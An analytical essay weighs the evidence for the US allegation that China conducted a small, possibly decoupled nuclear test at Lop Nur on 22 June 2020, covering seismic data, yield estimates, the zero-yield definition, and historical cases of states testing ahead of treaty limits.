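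The analysts in the article mostly kept to this distinction. Babiarz said that "the overall indications are that they're preparing to test", but he called the complex from 2017 only a possible place to prepare nuclear devices. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment thought China was making preparations that would let it resume testing. Neither claimed the images showed that China had tested, and nuclear experts saw no sign that a test was imminent. American intelligence officials said the construction was obvious but its purpose unclear, and that Xi might not test unless the United States or Russia did so first. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had often met China's top weapons scientists, also saw the work as a hedge. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the concerns as "clutching at shadows".

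The timing partly supports the idea of a hedge. In 2018 the Trump administration said the United States must remain ready to resume testing, and news of its discussions about a restart leaked in 2020. Babiarz saw the first drilling rig in 2021. But China had already built the new complex by 2017, so these American statements cannot explain why the work began. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, also thought the scale of the rebuilding went well beyond anything at the American and Russian sites.

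### Whether zero yield means the same to everyone

Even if investigators proved that a tiny chain reaction had occurred at Lop Nur, China might argue that it had never promised to avoid one. The State Department conceded in 2019 that American efforts in the 1990s "did not produce a documented agreement" among the nuclear powers on a definition of a nuclear explosion that matched zero yield. Hersman went further and called the zero-yield standard "neither internationally agreed nor legally binding".

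She is right that it is not legally binding, since the treaty is not in force and the moratoria are voluntary. It is less clear whether states agreed on it. The department also wrote in 2019 that by the end of the negotiations every party understood that the United States intended a zero-yield treaty, and that senior officials of all five nuclear powers, including China and Russia, had made statements confirming this. Liang also treats zero yield as the negotiators' shared understanding.

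The record of the talks mostly supports this view. In 1994 four of the nuclear powers argued over how small an explosion to allow, which they would hardly have done if they had believed that a ban on nuclear explosions left small ones legal anyway. China's early proposal was stricter than zero yield, and Sha did not object when Holum told the conference that the treaty meant zero yield.

But the negotiators left "nuclear explosion" undefined, and an earlier agreement, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, had used a narrower criterion. That treaty limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. As the United States interprets its rules, Russia has to give notice of a test only if it expects nuclear energy to escape through a break in the container around the device, so it would not have to report a supercritical experiment inside a vessel that stayed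 intact. Russian or Chinese officials could apply the same idea to the CTBT and decide that a tiny, fully contained test is not an explosion. China is not a party to the earlier treaty, and there is no public evidence that it reasons this way.

This argument could excuse only very small experiments. In 2026 the United States accused China of preparing a test with a yield of hundreds of tons, which would be a nuclear explosion under any plausible definition.

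## The disputed event of 22 June 2020

At 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time on 22 June 2020, a seismic station in eastern Kazakhstan recorded a faint tremor from the area around Lop Nur, about 450 miles away. The American government says a secret nuclear test caused it. The United States has publicly given no other date for an alleged Chinese test since July 1996, so the case that China cheated on the ban depends heavily on what happened that day.

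### The accusation and China's denial

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, made the charge in Geneva on 6 February 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired the day before, and he spent most of his speech arguing that the next agreement must include China. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026), he said that China "has conducted nuclear explosive tests", including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He said the Chinese military concealed the tests because it knew they violated China's commitments, but he gave no evidence for any of these claims.

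DiNanno said in the speech that Chinese testing included "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons", which could mean that China had already set off explosions that large or only that it planned to. When a reporter asked about this on 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, said he had no more information. The United States has accused China of preparing tests of that size but has not clearly accused it of carrying one out.

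Yeaw, a nuclear engineer, gave most of the technical details at the same event, hosted by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. According to the institute's transcript, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw* (2026), he identified the station as PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, and gave the magnitude as 2.75. He saw "very little possibility" that the seismic event was anything but an explosion. When a Japanese journalist asked whether the conclusion relied more on circumstantial evidence than on intelligence, he only repeated the seismic details. On 23 February he was a little more careful, telling the Conference on Disarmament that it was "a probable explosion", according to the Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

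DiNanno also used the charge to explain President Trump's October 2025 announcement that the United States would test "on an equal basis". He said the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that broke those countries' moratoria. Yeaw said the phrase did not mean returning to huge atmospheric explosions, and told his audience to look to China or Russia for the standard. Taken literally, that standard would mean small underground tests with a chain reaction. But the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had already said that the American tests would not include nuclear explosions. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* reports that DiNanno told a Senate committee on 24 March that officials were still working out how to carry out the order.

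Shen Jian, China's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, said on 23 February that China had never done anything to violate the treaty and that the accusation was "merely a pretext" for American testing. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a comment from a Japanese foreign policy institute, quotes similar statements. China has not accused the United States of conducting secret tests.

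The claim about a pretext has some basis. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a study from a German foreign policy institute, points out that the American moratorium has a clause allowing the United States to resume testing if another state tests. The accusation is therefore useful to American officials who want to resume testing. But it might also be useful to them if it were true, so their motives don't tell us much about what happened in 2020.

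### What the monitoring network recorded

Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, released two statements about the event. On 6 February he said that the monitoring system had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February he said that it had recorded "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", at the time Yeaw gave (CTBTO, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the network can detect a tremor without being able to identify its cause. Yeaw, however, treated the organisation as having been slow to recognise the truth.

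Floyd's second statement gives about 500 tons as the yield from which the network can identify an event as consistent with a nuclear explosion. Analysts can detect an event just by seeing that the ground moved, but to identify it they need enough clear recordings to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The two events of June 2020 were far too small for that, and Floyd said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

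Seismologists can find much smaller events at a place where they have recorded explosions before. They have a computer search new data from a station for the pattern that an old test produced there. Waves from the same spot travel through the same rock, so a weaker explosion produces a smaller version of that pattern, which the computer can find even when noise almost hides it. In a 2020 report that Liang quotes, Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, wrote that the network might detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites this way. Detecting such an event doesn't show that a nuclear device caused it.

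Kitov (2026) applies this kind of matching to the records from that day in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, a preprint released before peer review. He starts from three possibilities: an explosion was too small for the network to detect, the organisation's data centre missed it, or nothing happened.

The network recorded two events, but Yeaw spoke of "a singular explosion" and did not explain the second. According to the SWP study, an explosion in an underground cavity can make the roof fall in and cause a second tremor, which is exactly what the station in Kazakhstan recorded.

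That is too confident. A roof falls in where the explosion took place, but the CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart. These locations may be well off because the signals were so weak, and NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, cautioned that it could not determine exactly where the event it detected took place. A collapse is possible if the two events happened in the same place, but not if they were anywhere near as far apart as the coordinates suggest. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that ordinary earthquakes can also come in closely spaced pairs.

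The collapse theory also fits awkwardly with decoupling. A cavity muffles an explosion most when its walls flex and spring back, and one that collapses seconds after the explosion has not held up well. If the second tremor is evidence of a cavity, it is therefore also a reason to be more cautious about assuming that the cavity muffled the explosion by the full amount.

### Explosion or earthquake

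The strongest public evidence for an explosion is the mix of seismic waves. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so it mainly produces compressional waves, which move the ground back and forth along their direction of travel. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce strong shear waves, which move the ground from side to side. A high ratio of compressional to shear waves therefore suggests an explosion.

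NORSAR found a small signal at the right time, with compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves. In a statement of 19 February, quoted by Liang, it said that this pattern "can be consistent with explosive sources". But it warned that natural earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when analysts have only one good station, and it would neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

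Relying on one station is a serious limitation because earthquakes send out waves unevenly. In some directions from a fault, the compressional waves are strong and the shear waves weak, as they are in an explosion. Seismologists usually get around this by averaging over stations on different sides. With a single station, they can't rule out that the station lies in one of those directions. Ben Dando, who runs NORSAR's seismology, told Brumfiel that a natural event was still possible and that he would not call the evidence strong or conclusive.

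Larger events at or near the test site have been far easier to study than the one in 2020. On 27 February 2022 a tremor of magnitude 4.8 occurred close to the site. Each whole step on the magnitude scale means ten times as much ground motion, so this tremor shook the ground about 110 times as strongly as the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings of it from across Central Asia and found that they resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of past nuclear tests. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996.

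The 2022 earthquake also suggests that small natural tremors near Lop Nur are fairly common. As a rough rule, earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each one-unit drop in magnitude. An area that has one earthquake of magnitude 4.8 would then have around a hundred of about magnitude 2.75 or above over the same period. So an analyst who finds a slightly odd tremor there should start by assuming it is probably an earthquake, and needs fairly good evidence to conclude otherwise. The ratio of waves is some evidence, but from one station it probably isn't enough.

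American intelligence has made this kind of mistake before. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), a briefing from a Polish research institute, recalls that in 1997 the CIA at first took an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. The briefing still leans towards accepting the American assessments of the 2020 event, which it dates to the Biden administration. It argues that the sources must be good because members of Congress with access to classified information have not disputed the assessments. This is weak evidence, since those members could have other reasons for not speaking.

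Even if the event was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Yeaw argued that the signal came from one blast, whereas mines usually set off many charges in quick succession. A single blast would rule out ordinary mining, but not one large charge of conventional explosive. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst in Australia (not the energy secretary), told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have produced the shaking. He also thought that nothing released so far tied the signal uniquely to the test site.

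A test site is a plausible place for such a blast. The American nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off conventional explosives underground between 2021 and 2023 to learn what signals small hidden nuclear tests produce. China could have done something similar. A subcritical experiment would be an odd explanation. SWP puts the fission energy in American subcritical experiments at about 0.1 milligrams of TNT, so nearly all the shaking would have to come from the chemical explosive around the plutonium. A blast of several tons would be unusually large for such an experiment.

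Satellite images provide little evidence for or against a test. In the CSIS study *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial pictures of the northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. A tunnel that workers had finished before March would also look the same in both pictures.

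The two analysts also searched public earthquake databases and found nothing at Lop Nur that day. The databases leave out very small events, so this is little evidence that nothing happened. They found a magnitude 4.1 earthquake some 200 kilometres from the site, which people could confuse with the disputed event. EMSC, a European earthquake centre, lists it at magnitude 4.2 near the city of Ürümqi, 80 minutes after the tremor that Yeaw described.

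The United States may have better evidence that it has not released. Science lists evidence that could reveal a small test: pictures of equipment before its installation, intercepted conversations among weapons scientists, or radioactive gas collected by American aircraft. In February unnamed sources told CNN that evidence from a later review of the event had persuaded American officials that China was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, according to HotNews.ro's *China dezvoltă o nouă generație de arme nucleare, avertizează serviciile americane* ("China is developing a new generation of nuclear weapons, American agencies warn"). A seismic signal alone could hardly support that conclusion, so if the report is accurate, the officials probably have other evidence.

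That might also explain why the accusation took more than five years. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest another possible explanation, that analysts learned from the NNSA's experiments to recognise signs they had missed in old data. Without the secret evidence, an outsider can reasonably believe that the tremor was real and may have been an explosion, but has little basis for saying that it was nuclear.

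### From magnitude to yield

If the event was an explosion, its magnitude gives a rough idea of its size. The rule of thumb used earlier for China's declared tests can be turned around to give the yield:

yield in kilotons = 10^((magnitude − *a*) / 0.75)

Here *a* again depends on the rock and the path of the waves. With *a* = 4.25, a magnitude of 2.75 gives 10^(−2) kilotons, or 10 tons. SWP reports that the State Department also estimated 10 tons for an explosion packed tightly into rock. But on 17 February Yeaw said that the yield was impossible to tell.

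Other estimates differ roughly as much as expected from different values of *a*. Weitz gives a yield of about five tons, and Dando told Brumfiel it would be perhaps tens of tons. The table shows the value of *a* that each estimate would require, using 30 tons for Dando's. It also shows how the figures would change if decoupling had weakened the signal.

| Yield if tightly buried | Estimate from | Value of *a* | Decoupled by a factor of 20 | By 40 | By 70 |
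|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | Weitz | 4.48 | 100 tons | 200 tons | 350 tons |
| 10 tons | State Department, via SWP | 4.25 | 200 tons | 400 tons | 700 tons |
| 30 tons | Example of Dando's "tens of tons" | 3.89 | 600 tons | 1,200 tons | 2,100 tons |

The formula is less reliable here than for the tests of the 1990s, because seismologists derived such rules mainly from kiloton-scale explosions and this event would be a hundred times smaller. If magnitude fell by 1.0 rather than 0.75 for each tenfold drop in yield below a kiloton, the same signal would mean about 32 tons instead of 10. A measurement from one station can also easily be wrong, and an error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the yield by a factor of 2.5. The 10-ton figure is therefore a rough estimate, and the yield could reasonably be anywhere from a few tons to a few tens of tons.

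By the same rule, a tightly buried explosion of 500 tons, the size that the monitoring network can identify, would have a magnitude of about 4.0 and shake the ground nearly 20 times as strongly as the event did.

The columns on the right depend on the physics of decoupling. An explosion in close contact with rock crushes it and pushes it outwards, which sends strong seismic waves through the ground. In a large cavity, the hot gas first spreads into the empty space, so its pressure is much lower when it reaches the walls. The rock flexes rather than breaking, and less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield that would produce the same signal in close contact with rock.

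The largest decoupling factor on record is 70, from a test in a salt dome, according to the 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences that Liang summarises. The report's estimate for hard rock is only 20 to 40. Rodgers and Bermudez think Lop Nur suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang points out that China's tests there took place in granite and other rock. A layer of salt on a dry lake bed is also very different from a deep salt dome. So the 700-ton figure is best treated as an extreme case. If the State Department's estimate is right and the decoupling worked well, the best range to use is 200 to 400 tons.

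These larger figures are all inferred rather than measured. The station would have recorded the same weak signal from 10 tons exploded against solid rock as from 200 tons exploded in a cavity. To reach 200 tons, an analyst has to assume that there was a cavity and that it weakened the signal by at least the lower factor the report expected in hard rock. The National Academies considered the amount of decoupling uncertain enough to be a serious technical problem for the tester too.

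SWP's study makes the mistake of assuming most of what it is trying to show. It assumes the event was a decoupled explosion, arrives at a yield of 200 to 400 tons, and then argues that such a large yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical blasts in permitted experiments are smaller. Without the assumption of decoupling, the yield is small enough for Wright's chemical explosion.

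### What small tests are useful for

The size would also determine what China could have learned. According to the National Academies, tests under 100 tons can help with safety and simple fission devices, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton can help with compact weapons and check some untested implosion designs.

The event does not look like a planned hydronuclear experiment, which normally releases very little energy. In 1994 the United States wanted the treaty to allow explosions of up to 1.8 kilograms, and even five tons is more than 2,500 times that. When Brumfiel asked about the distinction, Yeaw replied only that hydronuclear experiments also involve a chain reaction. A chain reaction is enough for a violation under the zero-yield reading, but the distinction matters a great deal for how useful the test was.

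If the explosion was tightly buried and yielded about 10 tons, a safety test is perhaps the best nuclear explanation. Designers want a warhead to be one-point safe, meaning that it will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its chemical explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a fire or a crash. They can test this by deliberately setting off the explosive at one point, as the United States did in several series of tests in the 1950s. China's scientists also had an interest in safety. They told American visitors in 1993 that they still needed tests for their work on explosives that are harder to set off by accident.

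SWP objects that 200 to 400 tons would be unusually high for a safety test. That is true of a test that goes to plan, but designers run safety tests because they are unsure what will happen. Rodgers and Bermudez describe an American safety test in December 1957, Coulomb-C, that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced an evacuation of part of the test site. China might have had a similar accident. SWP accepts this possibility only if the event was isolated. DiNanno spoke of several tests, but he gave a date for only one.

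A safety test would still break the ban, which makes no exception for such tests. SWP asks why China would deny a safety test if it was harmless, and the answer is that admitting it would mean admitting a violation. The violation would be less worrying, though, because a safety test would make existing weapons safer without adding much to what they can do.

Most American and European analysts put more weight on new weapons. According to Rodgers and Bermudez, the Pentagon judged in its 2025 report on the Chinese military that China is probably seeking weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, which would give it more options in a regional war. CNN's sources also mentioned low-yield weapons that China could use if the United States defended Taiwan, and small warheads that would let one missile carry several. PISM also points to hypersonic missiles, which may need smaller warheads than China has.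 Weitz suggests that tests could help designers use less nuclear material in each warhead, which would be valuable to China because its arsenal grew from about 260 warheads to 600 in the ten years to 2025.

These are good reasons for China to want tests, but they have applied every year since about 2015, so they are weak evidence that it tested on 22 June 2020. PISM also notes that China can enlarge its arsenal without new nuclear explosions, because it can build more warheads of designs it has already tested and simulate them on supercomputers. But China has only 45 tests to check its simulations against, and SWP says it recorded them with relatively poor instruments. Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest a less sinister motive, that Chinese scientists wanted to learn how to detect decoupled tests by other countries.

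A secret test would also be a poor replacement for the tests China gave up in 1996. Even the extreme case based on the State Department's figure, 700 tons, is below the one kiloton that Ray Kidder said in 1993 was enough to test the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon at reduced yield. China could learn something useful about compact fission devices from such tests, but it could not set off a complete new thermonuclear warhead without other countries detecting it. If China has cheated, it has still kept to the ban on large tests, which is the part that limits its weapon designers most.

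Cheating would be risky for China, too. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the Associated Press that a proven test would badly damage its reputation as a responsible nuclear power. Yeaw argued that states don't take such risks without expecting a significant gain, but his argument works only if one already accepts that China took the risk. For someone who is undecided, the potential damage and modest benefit make a test somewhat less likely.

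### How the dispute could be settled

China probably already has data that could resolve much of the dispute. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that foreigners mostly cannot use. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from close to the event, and proposed encouraging China to point others to them. Recordings from several sides of Lop Nur could fix the location and show whether the mix of waves was the same in every direction. This could establish whether the event was an earthquake, but probably couldn't distinguish a small nuclear explosion from a chemical one.

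China has not released such data, and SWP counts its failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation against it. That is partly fair. A government can't easily prove that it didn't test, but if the tremor was an earthquake, China could easily embarrass Washington by publishing a few old recordings. On the other hand, China is secretive about Lop Nur and might refuse even if the data cleared it. Yeaw said in Geneva that in earlier talks China had also rejected seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site.

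The other main proposal is to allow visits to the test sites. Rodgers and Bermudez recommend reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, Nevada and Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic site. Weitz suggests that China invite an international team, including Americans, to the site of the tremor. He thinks this unlikely, noting that China restricted foreign access to information on the origin of Covid-19. According to SWP, the Biden administration invited observers from the other nuclear powers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

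Inspectors who arrived now would find little fresh evidence. They could look for a hidden cavity with instruments that measure small changes in gravity or in how well the ground conducts electricity. The CTBTO planned to try out such equipment in an exercise in Namibia in 2026. But inspectors would first have to know where to look, and the published coordinates cover a wide area. PISM doubts that anyone can now settle the matter objectively, given the time that has passed. Regular visits would be more useful for the future, because inspectors could watch new experiments or take measurements soon afterwards.

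Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest that the five nuclear powers agree on a definition of a nuclear test. If Washington insists on testing, they would prefer an agreement that permits and monitors very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, to secret and escalating tests. Such an agreement would end some arguments about cheating, but it would give up the zero-yield standard and legalise most of the range of yields in which the National Academies thought a state could improve compact weapons. China would probably benefit more than the United States because it has conducted far fewer tests.

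Yeaw said on 17 February that the United States had sent China and Russia cables about the issue. He was due to meet the Chinese delegation in Geneva a week later. He said that wider talks on nuclear stability might cover testing and ways to verify it. When a reporter asked whether Trump would raise the allegation with Xi, Yeaw said he did not know.

By August the public evidence had barely changed. SWP's study that month called the seismic evidence inconclusive but urged the German government to take seriously the possibility that China had tested, and more than once. It also argued that the United States would harm itself by testing in response, since China and Russia have more to learn from new explosions than it does. Even a simple American test would take the NNSA six to ten months to prepare under a Clinton-era directive, and one with full instruments would take two to three years.

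The NNSA has meanwhile tried to improve detection. On 30 September 2026, it set off conventional explosives in a Nevada tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. WinFuture's *USA führen Spreng-Experiment zum Aufspüren von Atomtests durch* (2026) ("US conducts explosive experiment to detect nuclear tests") says the aim was to refine existing measuring methods. Because the Americans know exactly how much explosive they used, they can compare that amount with the signal and work out how much the tunnel weakened the signal. That could reduce the uncertainty about decoupling in rock like Nevada's, though the rock at Lop Nur may behave differently.

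In November, China, Russia and the United States promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but not arms control talks. They could discuss the 2020 event there, or agree to exchange seismic data, without negotiating a treaty.

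## How other nuclear states acted before test limits

Other nuclear states have also hurried to test before a limit. France held a last series of tests in 1995 and 1996 before signing the ban, and the United States rushed through a dozen large underground tests before a limit on yield began in 1976. But the Soviet Union and the United States have also stopped testing without an obvious last burst. When the United States stopped, its law still allowed up to 15 more tests, but the government held none.

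### France, 1995–96

President François Mitterrand suspended French testing on 8 April 1992. He wrote to the other nuclear powers that he had stopped the tests scheduled for that year but might reverse the decision if nobody followed his example, according to *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026), an exhibition by the French atomic energy commission (CEA). In July 1993 he and President Clinton agreed to work together for a complete ban. France did not test again while he was in office.

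His successor, Jacques Chirac, announced on 13 June 1995 that France would hold eight more tests between September 1995 and May 1996 and then sign the treaty, according to FAS. Chirac's military advisers wanted data that would let scientists replace explosions with computer simulations, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. The defence ministry gave the same purpose for the first test, on 5 September, in a statement reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive (2001). France would have needed such data much less if it had expected to keep testing, so the coming ban was probably the main reason for the series.

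France had reasons to resume testing besides the coming ban. *Peking takes its last chance to push the button* (Bellamy, 1995) reported that France was developing smaller warheads for submarine missiles. It would have wanted to test those anyway. Some of the eight tests may have been ones that Mitterrand had put off. The restart also followed a change of president rather than any change in the treaty's timetable. Mitterrand had known about the ban for almost two years and waited, while Chirac decided to test within weeks of taking office.

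Atomic Archive's *France's Nuclear Tests* lists 21 tests for 1989 to 1991, or seven a year. France's last series ran at about twice that rate, with six tests in less than five months. But if France had continued at seven a year from January 1992 to January 1996, it would have held about 28 tests. Even with the last series, it tested far less in those years than it would have without the moratorium.

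The political backlash surprised the French government. The tests led to international protests and a boycott of French goods, according to the CTBTO. The Independent wrote that the government had both underestimated and misunderstood the opposition. Strategic analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* judged that the political harm almost certainly outweighed the military gain. Defence minister Charles Millon complained on television that Mitterrand had conducted 86 tests. The contrast with the reaction to those earlier tests suggests that testing does more political harm once most other states have stopped.

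Chirac ended the series on 29 January 1996, after six of the eight planned tests. The sixth was the largest, at about 120 kilotons. Chirac said the tests had secured a modern and reliable defence for France, which implies that the scientists could do without the other two. But the Los Angeles Times' *France Ends Nuclear Tests, to Press for Ban* reports that he was due to visit the United States two days later, so he may have cancelled the other two partly to repair relations.

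France signed the treaty on the day it opened, later ratified it, and had dismantled its Pacific test site by August 1998. CEA calls France the only nuclear-weapon state to have closed all its test facilities. The exhibition also presents France as a champion of zero yield, without mentioning that in 1994 French negotiators had wanted to allow explosions of 100 to 300 tons.

### The threshold treaty, 1974–76

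On 3 July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The limit was due to begin on 31 March 1976, according to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976), so the two countries had 21 months to hold larger tests. The former Soviet diplomat Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that they left the exact figure to be agreed at the signing summit. Weapons designers therefore couldn't have planned around 150 kilotons for long beforehand.

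This makes it possible to compare American testing before and after the signing. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), the official list, gives a yield or yield range for each test in these years.

| Period | All American tests | Above 200 kilotons | 200 kilotons or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 21 months before the signing | 42 | 1 | 41 |
| From the signing to 31 March 1976 | 44 | 12 | 32 |

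The total barely changed, but the laboratories held fewer small tests and increased the number of large ones from 1 to 12. The true number of large tests may be higher, because the list gives only a range of 20 to 200 kilotons for many explosions, and some of these may have exceeded 150. If the treaty had made no difference, each of the 13 large tests would have been equally likely to fall in either period, and the chance of at least 12 falling in the second would have been about 0.2 percent. Governments don't schedule tests at random, but this is much clearer evidence of a rush than China's record provides.

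The rush came late, with the first of the twelve tests on 14 May 1975, more than ten months after the signing. Seven took place between 3 January and 17 March 1976, including four within nine days in March. The shafts for these tests were about 2,500 to 4,800 feet deep, so crews probably needed much of the first year to drill them.

The treaty probably affected the timing of the laboratories' tests more than the weapons they worked on. The list classes all twelve tests as weapons-related, and designers need years to develop a warhead, so they must have been working on at least some of these devices before July 1974. Without the limit, the laboratories might have spread the same tests over several more years. Competition with Moscow was presumably one reason the United States wanted the warheads, but it was nothing new, so it doesn't explain why the large tests bunched together just before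 the limit.

Timerbaev writes that the need for extremely large tests had already fallen by then, because missiles could carry several warheads each. The American rush is consistent with this, since none of the twelve explosions exceeded a megaton and warheads of several hundred kilotons were still useful.

It is harder to tell whether the Soviet Union also rushed. Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests* lists 104 tests totaling 21.2 megatons for 1971 to 1975, and 131 tests totaling 4.8 megatons for 1976 to 1980. Soviet tests clearly became smaller, but five-year totals can't show whether testing surged in the last months before the limit.

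The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, but the two governments agreed to keep to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The American list of tests shows no yield range above that limit for any later test. The United States hurried to test before the limit began, then kept to it for more than 14 years before it was legally bound.

### American and Soviet tests before the 1963 treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater but allowed them underground. The two years before the treaty were the most intense period of nuclear testing in history. The United States conducted 98 tests in 1962, including two with Britain. Atomic Archive lists 163 Soviet tests from 1961 to 1965, which produced more than three quarters of the total yield of all Soviet tests. The largest yielded 50 megatons.

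Rivalry explains this burst of testing better than the coming treaty does. The United States had observed a moratorium since 31 October 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would not test either. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a very large series, and the United States followed on 15 September. After almost three years without tests, both countries also had new designs to try.

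The dates of the American tests don't fit a rush before the treaty either. The United States held its last atmospheric tests in Nevada in July 1962 and in the Pacific that November, nine months before it signed. In 1963 it held only four more tests above ground, all surface experiments with Britain. If it had been rushing, it would probably have held more atmospheric tests that spring and summer.

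The prospect of a ban may still have played some part. The American tests of 1962 included a high-altitude series, Operation Fishbowl, which no underground test could replace. But for most weapons work, neither country had much need to hurry, because it could move its tests underground. The United States held 43 tests of its own in 1963, 45 in 1964 and 56 in 1968.

The run-up to the 1958 moratorium is a better American example from this era. The United States held 32 tests in 1957 and 77 in the first ten months of 1958, then none until September 1961. The number had already been growing, from 18 in 1956, and annual totals don't show how many of the 77 tests the moratorium brought forward. But such a large increase just before the halt suggests that some were brought forward.

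### The Soviet halts of 1985 and 1990

The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1985, but the United States did not join it. By December 1986, senior Soviet officials had decided that the moratorium could not continue. In a secret memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (UMD Digital Archive, 1986), they counted 23 American tests since the moratorium began and warned that continuing to hold back might harm Soviet security. The signatories included the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov.

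Soviet officials proposed to resume testing after the first American test of 1987, at roughly the same pace as before the moratorium. They thought this modest pace would preserve the goodwill the halt had earned abroad. They also wanted to announce that the Soviet Union would stop testing again whenever the United States did.

Atomic Archive lists 107 Soviet tests for 1981 to 1985, including civilian explosions. This five-year total doesn't show whether testing sped up in the months before the moratorium. But Moscow had little reason to rush, because it chose the date itself and could resume whenever it liked. It also didn't try to make up the missed tests afterwards. The list has only 49 tests for 1986 to 1990, though the moratorium took up just one of those years.

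The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990 at Novaya Zemlya, where it had held 31 underground tests in the site's northern tunnels and shafts over 26 years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. CEA dates the Soviet moratorium to October 1991, though Richelson dates it to 1990. If CEA is right, Soviet testers probably did not know in October 1990 that this test would be their last, so the absence of a final burst of tests is weak evidence about how a state behaves when it knows a deadline is coming.

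### The United States after 1992

The American halt is a much better counterexample. The United States last tested in September 1992 and began a moratorium on 2 October. Congress had set September 1996 as the end date for testing and allowed up to 15 tests before then. The government therefore had almost four years' notice and legal permission to test during that time, but did not.

American testing was already slowing down, from 15 tests in 1988 to 12 in 1989, 9 in 1990, 8 in 1991 and 6 in 1992, including joint tests with Britain. The American laboratories had carried out more than a thousand tests and, unlike China's, did not have a new generation of warheads waiting for approval.

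At the 1993 meeting in Beijing, Christopher Paine told the Chinese scientists that American experts disagreed about whether any safety tests were necessary, and that proposals ranged from none to 15. Ray Kidder, who had studied the test record, said that designers had almost always predicted yields well. The physicist Richard Garwin added that inspection and non-nuclear tests had revealed all the flaws found in well-tested American weapons. He thought the real uncertainty was the cost of maintaining the weapons without nuclear tests, not whether it was possible. These remarks come from the Natural Resources Defense Council, which wanted a ban, and officials at the laboratories might have made a stronger case for testing.

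Testing would also have undermined American diplomacy. Washington wanted other states to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, and Paine asked how it could achieve that while still testing. Clinton extended the moratorium again in March 1994, although China's test the previous October had given him a public reason to resume.

The United States also kept the option to test, and its Department of Energy still has orders to stay ready to resume underground tests if the supreme national interest requires it. A state that keeps its test site and crews has less reason to rush tests before a ban than a state that plans to close its site, as France did.

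### The cases compared

The entries for useful work and political cost in this table are judgements, while the rest come mostly from dates and test counts.

| Case | Notice period | Useful work left | Political cost of continuing | Pace before the limit | Conduct after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1992–96 | At least 3½ years | High: lighter warheads | Moderate, rising | About 2 a year, against 0.9 in the 1980s | No declared tests; disputed event in 2020 |
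| France, 1995–96 | About 3 years | Moderate: data for simulation, smaller warheads | High | 6 in under 5 months, after more than 3 years without any | Ratified and closed its test site |
| United States, 1974–76 (150-kiloton limit) | 21 months | Moderate: larger warheads | Low | 12 large tests, against 1 in the previous 21 months | Kept to the limit |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Hard to date | High, but mostly possible underground | Moderate | Very high in 1962, mainly because of rivalry | Continued underground |
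| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | Moscow chose the date | High | Low | About 20 a year | Resumed in 1987 |
| Soviet Union, 1990 | Probably none | Unclear | Rising | Falling | Declared a moratorium |
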